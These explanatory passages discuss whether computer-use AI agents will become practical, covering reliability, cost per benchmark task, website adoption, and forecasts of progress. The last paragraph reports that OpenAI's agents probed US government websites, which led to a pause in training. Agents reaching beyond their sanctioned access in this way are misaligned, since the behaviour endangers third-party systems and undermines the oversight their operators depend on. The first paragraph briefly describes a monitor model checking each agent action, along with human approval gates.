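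Reliability also determines how much work an agent saves. Sun observed that watching a slow agent can be less efficient than doing the job oneself, and that people can't properly review an agent that works too fast to follow. OpenAI addresses this by having another model check each action and letting companies decide which actions need a person's approval. Benchmark runs don't include the time these approvals take.

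A rising completion rate alone doesn't make an agent worth using, because cost is also an obstacle. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $351 per completed OSWorld 2.0 task, far more than most people earn in the 1.6 hours a typical task would take them. Prices will probably fall, as they have for cheaper models with similar scores.

Some websites may also resist agents. Sun acknowledged that sites funded by advertising can lose income when an agent visits in a person's place, because ad views by agents mostly don't count. Other sites are adopting WebMCP, a standard that lets agents use a site more directly while people keep using the ordinary page. If it spreads, agents could become more useful on the web without getting better at operating a screen.

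The third premise is the hardest to test. Open models can catch up by copying stronger ones, but this can't improve the strongest models. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a stronger model to copy, but it becomes slower and more expensive when a single attempt lasts an hour and usually fails. AI Futures Project expects progress to slow as growth in training compute and the number of researchers slows, unless AI takes over enough of the research to compensate.

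METR was more willing to extend the trend. In 2025 it thought that even fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might see exponential growth to days or weeks within five years. Growing from 20 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes about seven doublings, which would take two and a half years at 4.3 months each, or almost 12 years at the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's software. METR's only example of computer use from images was OSWorld, so it could not say whether such fields usually catch up or stall.

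Extrapolating a curve fitted to the scores of 2024 to 2026 means assuming that companies will keep training and releasing models at the same rate, but they can also choose to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.
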